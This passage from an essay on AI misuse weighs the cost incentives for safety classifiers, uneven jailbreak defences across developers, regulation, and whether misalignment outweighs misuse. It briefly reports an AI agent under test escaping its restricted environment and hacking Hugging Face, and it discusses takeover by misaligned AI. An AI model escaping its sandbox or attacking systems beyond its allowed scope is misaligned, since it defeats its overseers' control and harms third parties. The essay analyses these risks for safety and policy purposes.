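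Others see more value in safeguards on the model itself. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the 2024 essay, argues that the best place to intervene varies by case. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* generally recommends reducing harm or responding to it, because blunt limits on a model also block harmless uses, but it argues that such limits are acceptable when the possible harm is severe enough.

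That seems like the right division of work. An email filter can be the main defense against phishing because people can recover from a few successful scams. A pandemic could kill many people before outside defenses took effect, so restricting a model's help is worthwhile even if it only delays some attackers.

### Who pays for the safeguards

Amodei reports that Anthropic's classifiers make up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. Some competitors have classifiers too, but Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma in which each company saves money by removing its classifiers, even though everyone would be safer if every company kept them.

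A company would not bear the full cost of a catastrophe. Suppose classifiers cost a company $1 billion a year, and removing them adds a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so society should want the classifiers. But if the company is worth $500 billion and cannot lose more than that, its expected loss is only $500 million a year, and it would make more money without them.

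When competitors have weak safeguards, a company has even less incentive to pay for strong ones. If a dangerous user can easily switch to another model, the company's spending prevents fewer attacks, though it still protects the company from contributing to one.

Computing costs may become less of a problem. Anthropic's 2026 classifier design used far less computing power than the previous one, and Amodei suggests that companies could share such improvements. Blocking honest customers may cost companies more. Gleave points out that a company can afford to refuse many harmless biology questions but not many programming requests, because programming agents bring in much of the revenue and malicious code can closely resemble ordinary code.

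FAR.AI's results show that competitors do not all invest in comparable protection. Timm and colleagues found failures that they say the weaker companies could have prevented with publicly described methods other developers already use. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, some developers treat it as an emergency while others reply that fixing it is "not on our roadmap". Meta's tolerance of profitable scam advertising is another reason to doubt that self-interest will produce enough protection.

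Amodei therefore wants laws to supplement voluntary efforts, starting with transparency, and thinks the time for specific rules on biological weapons may be near. Anthropic would benefit if its competitors had to match its spending, but that does not make the argument wrong. Transparency alone would not force any company to keep a classifier, but it could show customers and governments which companies had removed theirs. Governments could also refuse to buy from companies that fell below a minimum standard.

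### Whether misalignment is the larger remaining risk

Some people conclude that, because institutions already handle misuse, the larger risk is now misalignment, in which an AI system itself pursues harmful aims. This follows only if those institutions work against catastrophic misuse, companies keep paying for them, and the remaining misuse risk is smaller than the risk from misalignment.

AI companies have teams that have caught spies, criminals and people developing weapons. The best safeguards also make it much harder for an amateur to get sustained help with a biological weapon. But nobody has shown that these teams stop nearly all dangerous users, and the differences between companies are a reason to doubt that every developer will pay for good protection.

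The institutions also cover only some kinds of misuse. In *Buck's Shortform*, Shlegeris distinguishes misuse by ordinary customers from misuse by powerful leaders, such as a president planning a coup or the head of an AI company trying to become a world dictator. A trust-and-safety team can ban a customer, but it has little power over the executives who employ it. Amodei thinks attempts to seize power are probably a substantially greater worry than destruction by small groups.

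There is some support for the idea that institutions are less prepared for misalignment than for misuse. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that rules against misuse resemble the regulation of other technologies, while no government is seriously considering rules against misalignment. The essay expects governments to handle both badly. Gleave also describes how an AI agent OpenAI was testing escaped its restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Because OpenAI had removed the model's cybersecurity safeguards for the test, Gleave blames inadequate control and monitoring more than a surprising change in the model's aims.

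Misuse and misalignment are also harder to separate than the comparison suggests. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that after the first step, an AI system attacking on its own would behave much like one attacking for a person. Software that detects a hacking agent could therefore help against both. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, warn that highly capable AI that reliably serves people's goals would also create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Progress in preventing misalignment could then make misuse worse, although they think some approaches could avoid this.

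Weak safeguards against misuse do not by themselves make misuse a larger risk than misalignment, because the comparison also depends on how large both risks were to begin with. Suppose misalignment has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. If misuse would have a 2 percent chance without safeguards, misalignment is the larger risk even if the safeguards do nothing. But if misuse would have a 40 percent chance without safeguards, safeguards that prevent three-quarters of it would still leave a 10 percent chance, twice the risk from misalignment.

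Greenblatt and Shlegeris make the more modest claim that most people can do more good by working to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI than by researching misuse of models that companies host. This could be true even if misuse were the larger risk, because it depends on how much one more researcher would help. FAR.AI's results partly support the claim, since the weaker companies could fix many of their failures with existing methods. That work needs engineers, money, and perhaps a law requiring it more than it needs new research.
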